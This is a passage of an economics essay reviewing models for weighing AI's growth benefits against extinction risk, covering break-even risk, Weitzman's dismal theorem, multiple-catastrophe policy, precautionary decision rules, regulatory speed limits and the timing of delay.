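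Agreement between estimates is weak evidence when they come from the same source. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably repeat their training data, which includes the published surveys, so adding them to a panel would mostly count the same researchers twice.

### Matching the gain to the danger

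Because the gain and the danger from AI rise together, a calculation that averages them separately comes out too favorable.

For example, suppose welfare is 100 without further AI development and 0 after extinction, and a program is equally likely to produce either of two systems. The weak one raises welfare to 104 and is safe. The powerful one raises it to 150 but has a 40% chance of causing extinction, so its expected welfare is 0.6 × 150 = 90. The program's expected welfare is therefore (104 + 90)/2 = 97, which is worse than no further development. Multiplying the average welfare without extinction, 127, by the average chance of survival, 80%, gives 101.6 and makes the program look worthwhile. A government that could stop at the weak system would get 104.

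Most economists forecast modest growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a median forecast of 2.5% a year for the United States overall, and 3.5% among economists if AI progress is rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the expert panel's median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress was 5%, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The table gives the break-even risk for each growth rate, calculated with Jones's formula and assuming that growth would otherwise be 2% and that mortality does not change.

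| Growth with AI | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (overall forecast) | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 3.5% (economists, rapid progress) | 10% | 2.1% |
| 5% (expert panel, rapid progress) | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10% (Jones's assumption) | 36% | 4.9% |

Each side can get the answer it wants by comparing a limit from one row with a risk estimate from another. An advocate of speed can compare the 4.9% limit for explosive growth with the 2% risk that experts expect from slow progress. A critic can compare the 0.8% limit with the AI Futures Project's 75%, although the 2.5% forecast mostly describes futures in which no such takeoff occurs.

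The panel's forecasts allow a fairer test because they pair a gain and a danger from the same scenario. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk is 3.2% and the added risk is 2.5 to 5 percentage points, so the gain and the danger roughly balance. At γ = 1, the acceptable risk is 18%, so the gain justifies the danger. However, these forecasts are medians. If the panel's mean were about three times its median, as in the 2023 survey, the added risk would be 7 to 14 points, which is well over the acceptable level at γ = 2 but still under it at γ = 1.

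Longer lives strengthen the case for rapid progress. The panel expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. If the full ten-year gain came halfway to 2100, it would raise the acceptable risk at γ = 2 to about 6%, far less than the 29% Jones got by assuming that AI immediately halves the death rate.

The panel also expects average life satisfaction to stay almost flat, at about 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, however fast AI advances. If welfare is measured by satisfaction, nearly all of the gain would come from the extra years of life. The money would also be unevenly spread, since the panel expects growth in emerging and developing economies to be close to 6% in 2050 even with rapid progress, compared with 4.4% in 2025.

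The probability of the rapid scenario is unclear. Experts gave it 23%, but they were predicting what share of the panel would later choose it as the best description of events. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that this is not the same as the scenario's probability. Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 61%. They disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

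### What markets reveal

Surveys cost respondents nothing, while investors lose money when they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore looked for signs of advanced AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In a standard model,

real interest rate = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is the discount rate, δ is the yearly hazard of extinction and g is expected growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push interest rates up. Comparing countries, the three economists found that long-term real rates do tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Since long-term rates were low when they wrote in 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether safe or deadly.

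Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later studied how US bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the same kind of model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

This is decent evidence about growth. At γ = 1, a confident expectation of 10% growth instead of 2% would add 8 percentage points to real interest rates, which would be hard to miss. The expert panel's rapid-progress forecast implies a catastrophe hazard of about 0.2% a year up to 2050. Even if every such catastrophe caused extinction, that would add only 0.2 points, a change that ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can hide.

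Investors also have little to gain from being right about extinction. Someone convinced that the world will end in ten years could borrow heavily and never repay, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and the only reward is ten years of higher spending. Betting against bonds or shares pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to collect. A 5% chance of extinction next year should lower the value of a share by only about 5%, because the share keeps its value in the other 95% of cases. A high share price for an AI company therefore shows that investors expect large profits if the world survives, but the risk of extinction could still be higher than most of them would accept.

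## Deciding when the worst outcomes have no reliable probability

Estimates of the danger from AI differ widely, and all of them are judgments about something that has never happened. A government can average them and compare the result with the break-even risk. But some economists think that this much ignorance is itself a reason for caution, and that averaging hides it. Others have looked for ways to decide without using probabilities.

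### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The paper is about climate, but it lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable catastrophes. Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem, and the argument for it has three steps.

The first step is about what people can learn from experience. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If economists knew the curve's spread, they could say that very large falls in consumption were extremely unlikely. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be much larger than their estimate. Averaging over all possible spreads gives a curve called Student's t, which looks much the same in the middle but has a fat tail.

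The second step is that an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), which rises without limit as consumption, c, nears zero. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

The third step multiplies these values by their probabilities. In the table, both curves give a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level or lower. The spread is estimated from about five observations.

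| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance if the spread is known | Chance × value | Chance if the spread is estimated | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| a hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 610,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 1,800 | 5.5 |
| a thousandth | 1 million | 1 in 670 billion | 0.0000015 | 1 in 12,000 | 82 |

When people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes, each deeper fall in consumption adds more to the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar than the one before, so that expected value is infinite. Deeper falls would soon stop mattering if the spread were known. More observations shrink the tail of the distribution but never make it thin. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has today for a little insurance against the worst outcomes.

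Weitzman did not recommend that, and instead put a floor under consumption at a level as bad as death. He set the floor using something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. If that value is 1,000 times a year's consumption and γ is 2, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If the value is 100 times a year's consumption, roughly what he thought right for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on a number that nobody knows, which Weitzman regarded as the real problem.

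### What the theorem needs

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail makes the expected value of an extra dollar infinite only if γ is also high enough. In his simplified version, γ must be at least 1 + k, where k measures how quickly the probability falls as losses get deeper. To estimate k, he collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimate was about 4.2 for all the disasters in the sample and 2.4 for the very worst. He took 3 as representative, which would require a γ of at least 4, and he thought this was higher than economists normally observe.

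That is decent evidence about wars and depressions, but it isn't conclusive. If k is 2.4, a γ of 3.4 is enough, and the finance studies of γ include values that high. These countries also provide little evidence about a worldwide collapse, because all of them had survivors and most had neighbors that could trade with them or send aid.

Nordhaus's other objection is more damaging. The theorem also requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He asks whether the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy it. Weitzman's original utility function implies that it should, however small the chance of a collision, even 1 divided by a number with a million digits, but no society behaves that way or has any reason to.

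Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, examined the case where the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling. In his example, γ is 2 and warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its former level. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. The table shows the expected value of an extra dollar, calculated with his formulas. Without warming, this value would be 1.

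| Value of a dollar stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 86% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| never | – | 13 | infinite |

With a ceiling at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the *stronger* case for action, because it puts more probability on bad but ordinary warming. That ceiling is a natural choice because, at 6°C, consumption has fallen to a seventh, the level at which life is no better than death under Jones's utility function with γ = 2.

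Weitzman (2011), writing in a symposium with both critics, said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular formulation. Those ideas hold up better than the infinity. People learn little from experience about events that almost never happen, and an analysis that assigns them zero probability leaves out what may be the most important part.

### Why extinction is a finite loss

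For people now alive, the loss from extinction has an upper limit of the kind Pindyck describes. With the utility function that Jones uses, an average American would lose six units of utility for every year they would have lived, and could lose more only in a disaster worse than death. A 1% chance of extinction lowers expected welfare by 0.06 units a year, and a one-in-a-million chance lowers it by 0.000006. Because the loss is limited, its probability matters again, and a small enough danger is worth accepting.

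The value placed on life also affects how much it is worth paying to avoid extinction. Under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, removing a 0.5% chance of extinction would be worth permanently giving up about 3% of consumption. Weitzman's 83% comes from assuming that civilization is worth far more than the lives of the people in it. That is a claim about future generations or culture, and it needs a separate argument.

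Ignorance still has an effect, but it works through the probability of ruin. In the first table, a fall to a hundredth of today's consumption is over 300 times as likely when the spread has to be estimated as when it is known. Forecasters have even less experience to draw on with advanced AI than with the climate. A forecaster who concludes from the lack of past AI catastrophes that the danger is negligible makes the mistake Weitzman warned about.

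Not every kind of ignorance favors caution, however. If the hazard is known to be 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2%, its average is still 1%, but the chance of survival is 57%, because there is no danger in half of the cases.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even with good probabilities, a government cannot assess the danger from AI in isolation, because pandemics, nuclear war and climate change compete for the same money. Pindyck points out that if removing each of twelve dangers were worth 10% of GDP, the total would be 120% of GDP, which no country could spend.

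Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that the problem arises well before society runs out of money. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless society prevents them. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption both now and at that date. Consumption today is 1, γ is 2, and welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so values closer to zero are better.

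| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe if the other remained. Each project costs 35%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet the best policy is to prevent only one. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so they feel further sacrifices more. They would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption for the second project, which is less than the 35% it costs.

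For catastrophes that can recur, Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule. If w is the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a danger and τ is the share it actually costs, define

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1.

The best set of projects is the one that maximizes

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

Benefits add up while costs multiply, and this can produce strange results. Suppose that removing the danger from AI is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of it, while removing either of two other dangers is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. With γ = 2, the rule gives these results:

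| Dangers removed | As good as raising consumption by |
|---|---|
| One of the other two | 28% |
| AI only | 33% |
| All three | 37% |
| AI and one other | 39% |
| The other two, but not AI | 41% |

The best policy is to accept the danger from AI and remove the other two. Yet a government that could remove only one danger should choose the one from AI, and removing all three would be better than removing that one alone. A government that tackled the worst problem first and then asked what else it could afford would therefore miss the best policy.

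This matters for AI only when reducing the risk is expensive. Spending 1% of GDP on safety research barely changes how much people can afford to spend on pandemic defenses, so a government can evaluate that research almost independently of other risks. Giving up advanced AI might cost a large share of future income, and the case for doing so is weaker if other dangers also require large sacrifices. The model also leaves out deaths, which Martin and Pindyck added in 2020.

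### Rules that use little or no probability

*Knightian uncertainty*, an economic term named after Frank Knight, describes situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* defends the idea against economists who deny that such situations exist, and suggests that AI may be an example.

The next table gives invented welfare figures for three policies. Welfare is 100 today and 0 after extinction. In the last column, the world faces another deadly threat, such as an engineered pandemic, that only advanced AI could stop.

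| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Only AI can stop another threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Build slowly | 115 | 60 | 80 |
| Never build | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first comparison leaves out the last column. If a government trusts a 5% estimate of the danger, its expected welfare is 114 for building at full speed, 112 for building slowly and 100 for never building, so it should build at full speed.

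Maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 0, 60 and 100, so it recommends never building. It would recommend this however small the danger, as would a rule that gives survival absolute priority. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend the same policy.

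Sunstein's precautionary principle for catastrophes is narrower. *Laws of Fear* argues for eliminating the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic and scientists cannot say how likely it is. One way to apply this to the table is to rule out any policy that could end in extinction, provided another policy avoids it, and then choose among the rest as usual. That rules out full speed. Building slowly then beats never building if the chance that AI is dangerous is below 27%. But the result depends heavily on which outcomes the government counts as catastrophes. If it also counts an outcome of 60, only never building is left.

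*Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. For example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. In one common version, the decision-maker judges each policy by the least favorable probability in a range. If the probability of danger is between 1% and 20%, full speed scores 96, building slowly 104 and never building 100. If the range extends to 30%, never building scores highest. A range from 0 to 100% gives the same answer as maximin.

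Weitzman thought a separate principle of aversion to unknown odds might be unnecessary, because ordinary expected utility already implies wariness of them when the possible losses have no limit. His reasoning does not apply to extinction, which is a finite loss to the living. A government that dislikes unknown odds therefore has to add that dislike as a value judgment.

### When not building is also dangerous

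The last column of the table changes several of these answers. Suppose the best guess is a 5% chance that the other threat exists, with a range of 1 to 10%.

| Rule | AI is the only danger | Not building is also dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare, 5% chance of each danger | Full speed | Full speed |
| Maximin | Never build | Build slowly |
| Precaution against extinction | Build slowly if the danger is below 27% | Build slowly |
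| Ambiguity aversion, AI danger of 1–20% | Build slowly | Build slowly |
| Ambiguity aversion, AI danger of 1–30% | Never build | Build slowly |

The cautious rules now lead to the same choice, building slowly, but only because the table leaves out the possibility that a slow program ends in extinction. If it can, every policy has a worst outcome of 0. Maximin then ranks them equally, and a strict precautionary rule forbids them all, which is the problem Huemer found with absolute rules. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, warned that universal precaution means "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all".

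Ambiguity aversion avoids the paralysis because it still takes some account of how likely each disaster is. It seems the most reasonable of the cautious rules for AI, but someone has to choose the range of probabilities. With a range as wide as the published estimates, from 0.1% to 75%, the rule would recommend never building, even when the other threat might exist, because of a single alarming forecast. It is useful only after people have argued about which estimates to take seriously.

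### Speed limits for a company that knows more than its regulator

A regulator may also be unsure what an AI company knows and what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the policy that does best under the worst possible combination of the two. In their model, scaling up a technology cannot be undone. The technology is either good or bad, and people learn which partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. The company learns at least as much as the regulator, and it may be more eager than society to go ahead, either because others bear some of the harm or because it gains disproportionately from success.

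The best policy is an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the company may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it would stop scaling up if it ran the technology itself, and changes it as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can do as it likes.

This works because the company will accept more risk than society should. Compared with never building, building slowly gains 15 if AI is safe and loses 40 if it is dangerous, so society should hold back if the probability of danger is above 15/55, or 27%. A company that receives the whole gain but bears only half the loss will hold back only above 15/35, or 43%. If it stops before reaching the cap, it must have learned something that put the probability above 43%, so society would want it to stop too, and the regulator does not need to know what the company found.

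Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, under slightly stronger assumptions, this is the only policy that both has the best worst-case guarantee and would still give the regulator reason to follow it later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), supported a fixed tax up to a hard quota and showed that policies without such a guarantee can do extremely badly.

The regulator still needs its own estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, which is the biggest unknown and is not covered by the guarantee. With the figures in the table, and AI as the only danger, the regulator would allow full speed at an estimate of 5%, allow only slow building at 15%, and impose a ban at 30%. If it also saw a 5% chance of a threat that only AI could stop, it would allow slow building at 30% instead of imposing a ban. The speed limit works well against a company that hides what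 it knows, but regulators with different estimates would still set very different limits.

Gan also applies worst-case reasoning to how much protection safety research provides. The regulator in this model promises a ceiling on the monthly risk and a delay of no more than 12 months, and must keep both promises however unproductive the research turns out to be. In the main scenario, the final AI model's danger without safety research is 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve it nearly six times. That would take about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and development can last at most 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and if it might be worthless, no rule can guarantee both promises. Like Weitzman's theorem, the model gives a usable answer only after someone decides how bad the worst case can be.

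### Tiny chances of vast value

If future generations count, the possible losses again have no obvious limit. Suppose humanity would have 10^30 descendants if it survived. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10^18 lives on average, over 100 million times the number of people now alive. A policy certain to save a billion people today would look trivial beside that. Under this reasoning, whoever assumes the largest future can win the argument even with weak evidence.

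Either side can use this reasoning. A critic can argue that AI has a tiny chance of destroying a vast future, and a supporter that it has a tiny chance of making one possible. The calculation then depends on which of these probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every remedy, including ignoring very small probabilities or putting a ceiling on value, has a drawback. They imagine a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one worth 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny increase in risk, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that promised 10^50,000 years but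 had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of risky choices must have at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory endorses the whole series of exchanges. A timid theory at some point allows a person to turn down an enormously larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Bounded utility is a form of timidity, which is why infinite wealth is not worth even quite modest levels of risk in Jones's model with γ = 2.

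Another philosopher, Hayden Wilkinson, defends following the tiny chances, a position usually called *fanaticism*, by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects fanaticism must at some point refuse a vastly better prize because its probability is very slightly lower. Their choices may also depend on things they can't affect. For example, if total value has a ceiling, the importance of saving people today depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, which depends in part on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt.

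These are serious objections to a ceiling as a theory of value, but a government does not have to settle the dispute to take AI risk seriously. Even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, or about one in 800, is large enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis without counting 10^30 descendants, though it is less than half the mortality risk that Americans faced from Covid-19. Fanaticism becomes important when someone defends a policy solely because it might change the odds of a vast future by one in a trillion. Even a fanatic needs to know whether the policy raises or lowers those odds, and there is usually no evidence either way for a change that small.

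## Comparing building now with building later or more slowly

A government that worries about advanced AI can build it later or more slowly, rather than at once or never, and use the time to make AI safer or learn more about its dangers. Waiting a year loses much less of AI's benefits than never building it, so a much smaller gain in safety or knowledge can justify the delay.

### The cost of one year

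Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI until the danger is lower, but he doesn't calculate a delay, though the formula from his build-or-not model is enough to do so. Suppose that consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, the effective discount rate is 2%, γ is 2, and adopting AI carries an immediate 5% chance of extinction.

- If society builds now, the future with AI is worth 341.67, so expected welfare is 0.95 × 341.67 = 324.58.
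- If it waits a year and the risk stays at 5%, people first live through an ordinary year worth 5.95. AI then arrives in a slightly richer world. The future from that point is worth 341.83, or 335.06 after a year's discounting. Expected welfare is 5.95 + 0.95 × 335.06 = 324.26.

The delay loses 0.32 units, but each percentage point of risk it removes gains 1% of 335.06, or 3.35 units. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.32/3.35, or about 0.1 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for logarithmic utility and for AI that also halves the death rate.

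| Case | Build now | Wait a year, same risk | Loss from waiting | Gain per point of risk removed | Cut in risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 324.58 | 324.26 | 0.32 | 3.35 | 0.10 points |
| γ = 1 | 522.50 | 519.04 | 3.46 | 5.40 | 0.64 points |
| γ = 2, AI halves deaths | 435.07 | 432.57 | 2.50 | 4.49 | 0.56 points |

A one-year delay leaves consumption about 8% lower at every later date. With γ = 2 this hardly matters, because people will be rich by then, but with γ = 1 an 8% loss reduces welfare as much in a rich world as in a poor one. If AI would halve the death rate, an extra 0.5% of the population dies during the year of waiting, and reducing extinction risk by about half a percentage point makes up for those deaths.

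With γ = 2 and no medical gains, never building is worth 325, slightly more than either option, because a 5% risk is just above the break-even level of 4.9%. Delay loses little in this case because the AI is worth so little, and it makes sense only if it leads to a lower risk.

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers a 5% risk to 4.5%. That reduction is more than enough to justify waiting with γ = 2, slightly too small if AI also halves deaths, and too small with γ = 1. Waiting is easier to justify at larger risks, because the same rate of progress removes more percentage points. At today's income, society should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to about 1.6% with γ = 2, 5.5% if AI also halves deaths, and 6.2% with γ = 1. In Bostrom's model, with the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to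 19%, mainly because he assumes that AI would nearly abolish ordinary deaths.

### Waiting to find out about harms

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody does safety work in the meantime, because it may reveal whether a technology is harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as cyberattacks that disrupt production. If so, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back and suffer the damage forever. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

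Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that such a disaster lies ahead. If it does, it arrives after 20 years on average, so every quiet year is good news. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (value of what it would lose if stuck),

where μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the chance per year that it arrives if it does, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. With μ at 20%, λ at 5% and η at one half, a sector that adopts immediately has a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck.

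Damages in the example range from one to five times what the new technology produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, it reaches every sector in about 40 years under the best plan. If it improves by 3.8%, that takes almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with its abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. Being stuck with the damage is then seven times as bad, while a short delay still gives up little compared with the enormous gains to come. By their formula, a sector with mid-range damages should switch after about 35 years with slower growth and 48 with faster growth.

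Those dates are of little use as advice on AI. The present value of 500 comes from a growth rate that happens to be just below the discount rate, and the formula has no solution when growth exceeds the discount rate, as it does at the 10% Jones assumes. The paradox also disappears in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. There, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

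The argument about incentives is stronger. A company that bears only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since the most harmful uses can be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms that earn money from disinformation. They show that a tax on use can correct the timing, but a single tax rate for every sector can't correct the order. Regulators can correct the order by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record elsewhere.

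All of this assumes that people learn at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024) considers what changes when people learn by using it. Learning from use generally favors faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it, because problems come to light sooner. He also warns that legal uncertainty can discourage useful work. Patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

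A hypothetical example shows how much the size of the first trial matters. Suppose AI adds 1 unit of welfare a year if it is safe and subtracts 9 if it is harmful, the chance that it is harmful is 20%, and a year of use reveals which it is.

| First step | If people can reverse it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy adopts | Expected loss of 1 in the first year, then a gain of 0.8 a year | Expected loss of 1 every year |
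| 5% of the economy adopts | Expected loss of 0.05 in the first year, then a gain of 0.8 a year | Expected loss of 0.05 in the first year, then a gain of 0.71 a year |
| Nobody adopts | Nothing gained or learned | Nothing gained or learned |

The small trial does best in both columns. This is a good argument for letting some hospitals or schools use existing models before others do, rather than delaying all use until it is proved safe. But it gives little reason to train a much more powerful model to see what happens. If the danger is that people lose control of the system, a trial in one laboratory could endanger everybody and leave nobody to apply what was learned.

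### Why standing still is not safe

Acemoglu and Lensman treat the old technology as harmless, as does much of the literature on growth and risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize this assumption in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* because a society that stops advancing still faces the dangers it already has.

Their argument rests on a way of adding up state risk. Instead of adding the hazard year by year, add it level by level:

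total state risk = sum, over all levels of technology, of (yearly hazard at that level × years spent there).

A society that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level of technology, so it faces half the total hazard, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. It must pass through those levels anyway unless it stops advancing forever, in which case today's hazard continues until catastrophe is almost certain. Society can survive in the long run only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero.

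In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a current hazard of about 0.1% a year and a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Skipping ahead by ten years of ordinary progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

At this hazard, a year's delay adds at most 0.1 percentage points of state risk. Safety work that cuts transition risk from 5% to 4.5% removes five times as much risk. State risk is therefore a weak objection to a short pause. It is a strong objection to a permanent ban, because 0.1% a year adds up to almost 5% over 50 years. Either objection holds only if AI would reduce those other dangers, and the expert forecasts discussed earlier don't suggest that it would.

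Their other reason for optimism is that richer societies buy more safety, so the hazard can rise at first and later fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and pollution has followed it in some countries. In their main model, if γ is above 1, the best policy cuts the hazard quickly enough to leave some chance of surviving forever. If γ is 1 or less, people keep wanting more consumption, and catastrophe comes eventually.

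This takes a long time in the simulation, which starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and uses a γ of 1.5. Under the best policy, people sacrifice nothing for safety until around 2049. In the long run, technology improves by 2% a year and consumption grows by only 0.8%, because the rest of the improvement goes to safety. Yet by Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas, the hazard falls by just 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. They call the long period without any sacrifice a potentially unappealing feature of a simple model. If advanced AI arrives within a decade or two, people won't have become rich enough by then for this mechanism to protect them.

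### When faster progress adds danger

Speed has a different effect on transition risk, which comes from each new advance. If every experiment carries its own fixed risk, running the same experiments in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged. Going faster raises the total if the monthly risk rises more than in proportion to speed. For example, if doubling the pace of development makes each month four times as dangerous, the total risk doubles, because there are half as many months. If it makes each month only 1.4 times as dangerous, the total falls by 30%.

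For AI, it seems more plausible that a faster pace makes each new model riskier. A laboratory that releases a model every month has less time to examine each one, and it may use a flawed model to build the next before anyone notices the flaw. On the other hand, some protections, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, cost no more for many experiments than for one, which favors running experiments close together.

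2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes the December 2025 version on combining the two kinds of risk. When the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, the safest growth rate may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Suppose, for example, that reaching advanced AI in five years carries a 5% transition risk, that taking twice as long halves that risk, and that the world faces a state risk of 0.1% a year in the meantime.

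| Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Sixteen years is the safest choice, and hurrying is as dangerous as taking 50 years. If the state risk were 1% a year, perhaps because existing AI systems were already dangerous, five years would be safest. Counting the gains from AI, which the example ignores, would favor going somewhat faster.

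2PM goes well beyond what Trammell and Aschenbrenner show when it takes their paper as proof that slowing down is a mistake and writes of risk that "It is outrun." Their main results concern an acceleration of all technology together, protective as well as dangerous. The 2024 version gives a counterexample in which safety measures improve independently of the dangerous technology. In that case, speeding up only the dangerous technology can reduce a decent chance of long-run survival to zero. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

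AI policy mostly has to deal with the unbalanced case, because training more capable models faster doesn't automatically speed up safety research, pandemic defenses or legislation. It may help with the first two, since AI can do research, but parliaments still pass laws at their usual pace.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan's model also shows how much a slower program would achieve and what it would sacrifice. During the takeoff to AI that dominates human experts, one laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator promises both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months. The limit on delay represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

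The laboratory can keep both promises most reliably by learning first and developing afterwards. For 12 months, it devotes all its computing power to safety research and does not advance capabilities. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, starting a year later. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much and can do the same capability research with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. The remaining 87.5% continues to go to safety.

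In the main scenario, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, all of it at the beginning, because they get no service until the takeoff ends in month 30. The 8% risk is for the case where safety research is only 69% as productive as expected, the lowest productivity at which the policy keeps the hazard under the ceiling. At the expected productivity, the risk falls to 2%. A regulator confident of that productivity could choose a milder version with seven and a half months of learning, in which customers keep part of their service during development. They would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would be 8%.

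Gan leaves it to others to decide whether the services are worth the risk, but in this scenario the policy's reduction in risk is worth far more than the services lost. Even if AI services were everything people consumed, losing 13% of them over five years would equal losing about eight months' consumption. Using Jones's figures of $10 million for a life and $40,000 for a year's consumption, if the catastrophe killed everyone, cutting its probability by about 0.3 percentage points would justify that loss, and the policy cuts it by 67 points.

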